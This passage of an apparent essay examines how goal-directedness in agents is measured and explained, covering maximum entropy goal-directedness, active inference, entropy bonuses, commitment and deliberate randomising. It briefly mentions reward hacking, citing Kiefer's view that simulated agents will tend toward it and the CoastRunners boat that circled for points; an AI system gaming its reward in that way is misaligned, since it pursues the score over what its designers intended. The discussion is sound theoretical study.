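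Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and a tennis player may want to win, or to win within an hour. They also imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a bad sense of smell, and so what the first believes about the second. Methods for analysing such situations become exponentially harder to apply as the number of decisions grows. They conclude that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

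MacDermott and colleagues would accept part of this, since they describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. But depending on that choice does not make the measurement arbitrary, because anyone who uses the same variables and utility function for the mouse will get 0.193. The example with two mice is a bigger problem, because the systems whose goals we most need to measure act among people and other programs.

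### Where preferences come from

These objectives can measure or describe a goal, but they do not explain why an agent has it. In each family, the goal comes from outside, as a utility function, a set of absorbing states or a preference distribution. The free energy principle seems to be an exception because it derives a system's preferences from the states it usually occupies. Friston and colleagues describe goal states as encoded in that long-run distribution. But the fact that a prisoner spends most of his time in a cell does not show that he wants to be there. In their engineering applications, the designer writes the distribution into the model, so the origin of the goal remains unexplained, as it does for other active inference agents.

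Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues from physics that motivation in living things is a matter of maximising entropy under constraints, which play a role similar to that of rewards. His example is a fire, which keeps itself going once someone has arranged the kindling, left gaps for air and supplied a spark. In his view, organisms likewise channel the restlessness of their own matter into action. Digital computers suppress that restlessness, because a program works only if small fluctuations in its transistors make no difference. He concludes that simulated agents lack real motivation even when their software minimises free energy, and that we should therefore expect problems such as reward hacking.

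Kiefer admits that his account of life and agency is so minimal that it "seems to rule nothing out", because every physical system fluctuates. He responds by asking at what scale the fluctuations produce coherent behaviour. A computer's fluctuations occur in its transistors, far below the level at which people attribute intelligence to the program.

The account may help to explain why living things move, but the constraints determine which way they go. A bee and a wasp both harness fluctuations, yet the bee collects nectar and the wasp hunts caterpillars. That difference comes from their bodies and evolutionary history, so evolution explains most of their goal-directed behaviour. Living things can also reward hack. People exploit badly designed targets, just as the boat in CoastRunners circled the lagoon because that earned points.

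In 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared active inference with expected utility maximisation and looked for a theory that could combine them by treating an agent as a coalition of smaller agents. Such a theory could explain why a committee, or a person with mixed feelings, pursues a goal that none of its parts fully shares. But the smaller agents also have goals, so the theory could explain where goals come from only if the agents got simpler at each level until they could be explained without goals.

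### One plan among equals

Firm commitment is one of two kinds of behaviour that all three families of objectives have trouble explaining. Suppose a household can spend each summer in either of two equally good villages and always goes to the same one. Expected utility allows this but gives no reason for it. An entropy bonus penalises it, because a coin toss between equally good options scores higher than always choosing the same one. A path entropy agent would also prefer to vary its summers, and an active inference agent with equal scores for the two plans would choose each half the time.

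A theorist could add a reward for familiarity, but then the villages would no longer be equally good. Changing the default policy is more promising, though the theorist would still have to explain that default. When all utilities are equal, the exponential formula returns the default unchanged, so a family whose default is loyalty stays loyal.

Suppose the default is each village's share of past summers, counting one imaginary summer in each to start with. After many years the share settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Only one family in fifty would end up going to the same village at least 99 per cent of the time. This kind of habit therefore produces a lasting tendency to favour one village far more often than it produces a commitment to one.

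MEG doesn't measure the commitment either. If there are two dull villages as well as the two good ones, and the utility function values the good ones equally, the best-fitting model gives each good village a probability of one half. A loyal family and a family that tosses a coin between the good villages then both score ln 4 − ln 2, or 0.693. If the observer instead searches for the best utility function, the loyal family's score rises to 1.386 with a function that favours its usual village, but the observer would be mistaking a commitment for a preference.

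### Choice or noise

Deliberate randomising is also hard to tell from a fault. A robot that takes the better route 73 per cent of the time may have an entropy bonus or a slipping wheel. One useful test is to vary how much reward the robot loses by taking the worse route. With an entropy bonus, the robot makes that mistake exponentially less often as the loss grows, but a slipping wheel causes it just as often.

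MEG partly captures this difference. Suppose an agent makes two choices, one with 1 unit of utility at stake and the other with 10, and gets each wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the observer could fit a separate β to each choice, the total score would be 0.99. With a single β, the observer has to predict more mistakes on the small choice than on the large one, which lowers the score to 0.64. This probably helps explain why a CliffWorld agent with 10 per cent random moves scored only 2.4 for the actual reward, while the optimal agent with a one-square goal scored 37.8.

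A robot with no entropy bonus can also pass this test. Suppose it misjudges the value of each route by a random amount, then chooses the one that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, its choices obey the exponential rule exactly. It makes large mistakes less often than small ones because a large difference in value is harder to misjudge.

What these objectives reward also depends on where the theorist draws the boundary between agent and environment. If a robot's motor randomly reverses 10 per cent of its commands, the commands may have no entropy while the movements have 0.325 nats. An objective that rewards varied movement would then reward the robot for the fault. If the theorist assigns the motor to the environment, the maximum occupancy principle does not reward this variation when w = 0, but does when w is positive. The risk term in expected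 free energy rewards varied outcomes whatever their source.

MacDermott and colleagues think that examining a system's internal mechanism might reveal its goals more reliably than observing its behaviour, though in 2024 they considered such methods immature. Looking inside may be essential for recognising deliberate randomising. The robot that used a fair coin to evade the thief did as well as possible, but its MEG is zero, the same as that of a robot whose broken steering sends it left or right at random.
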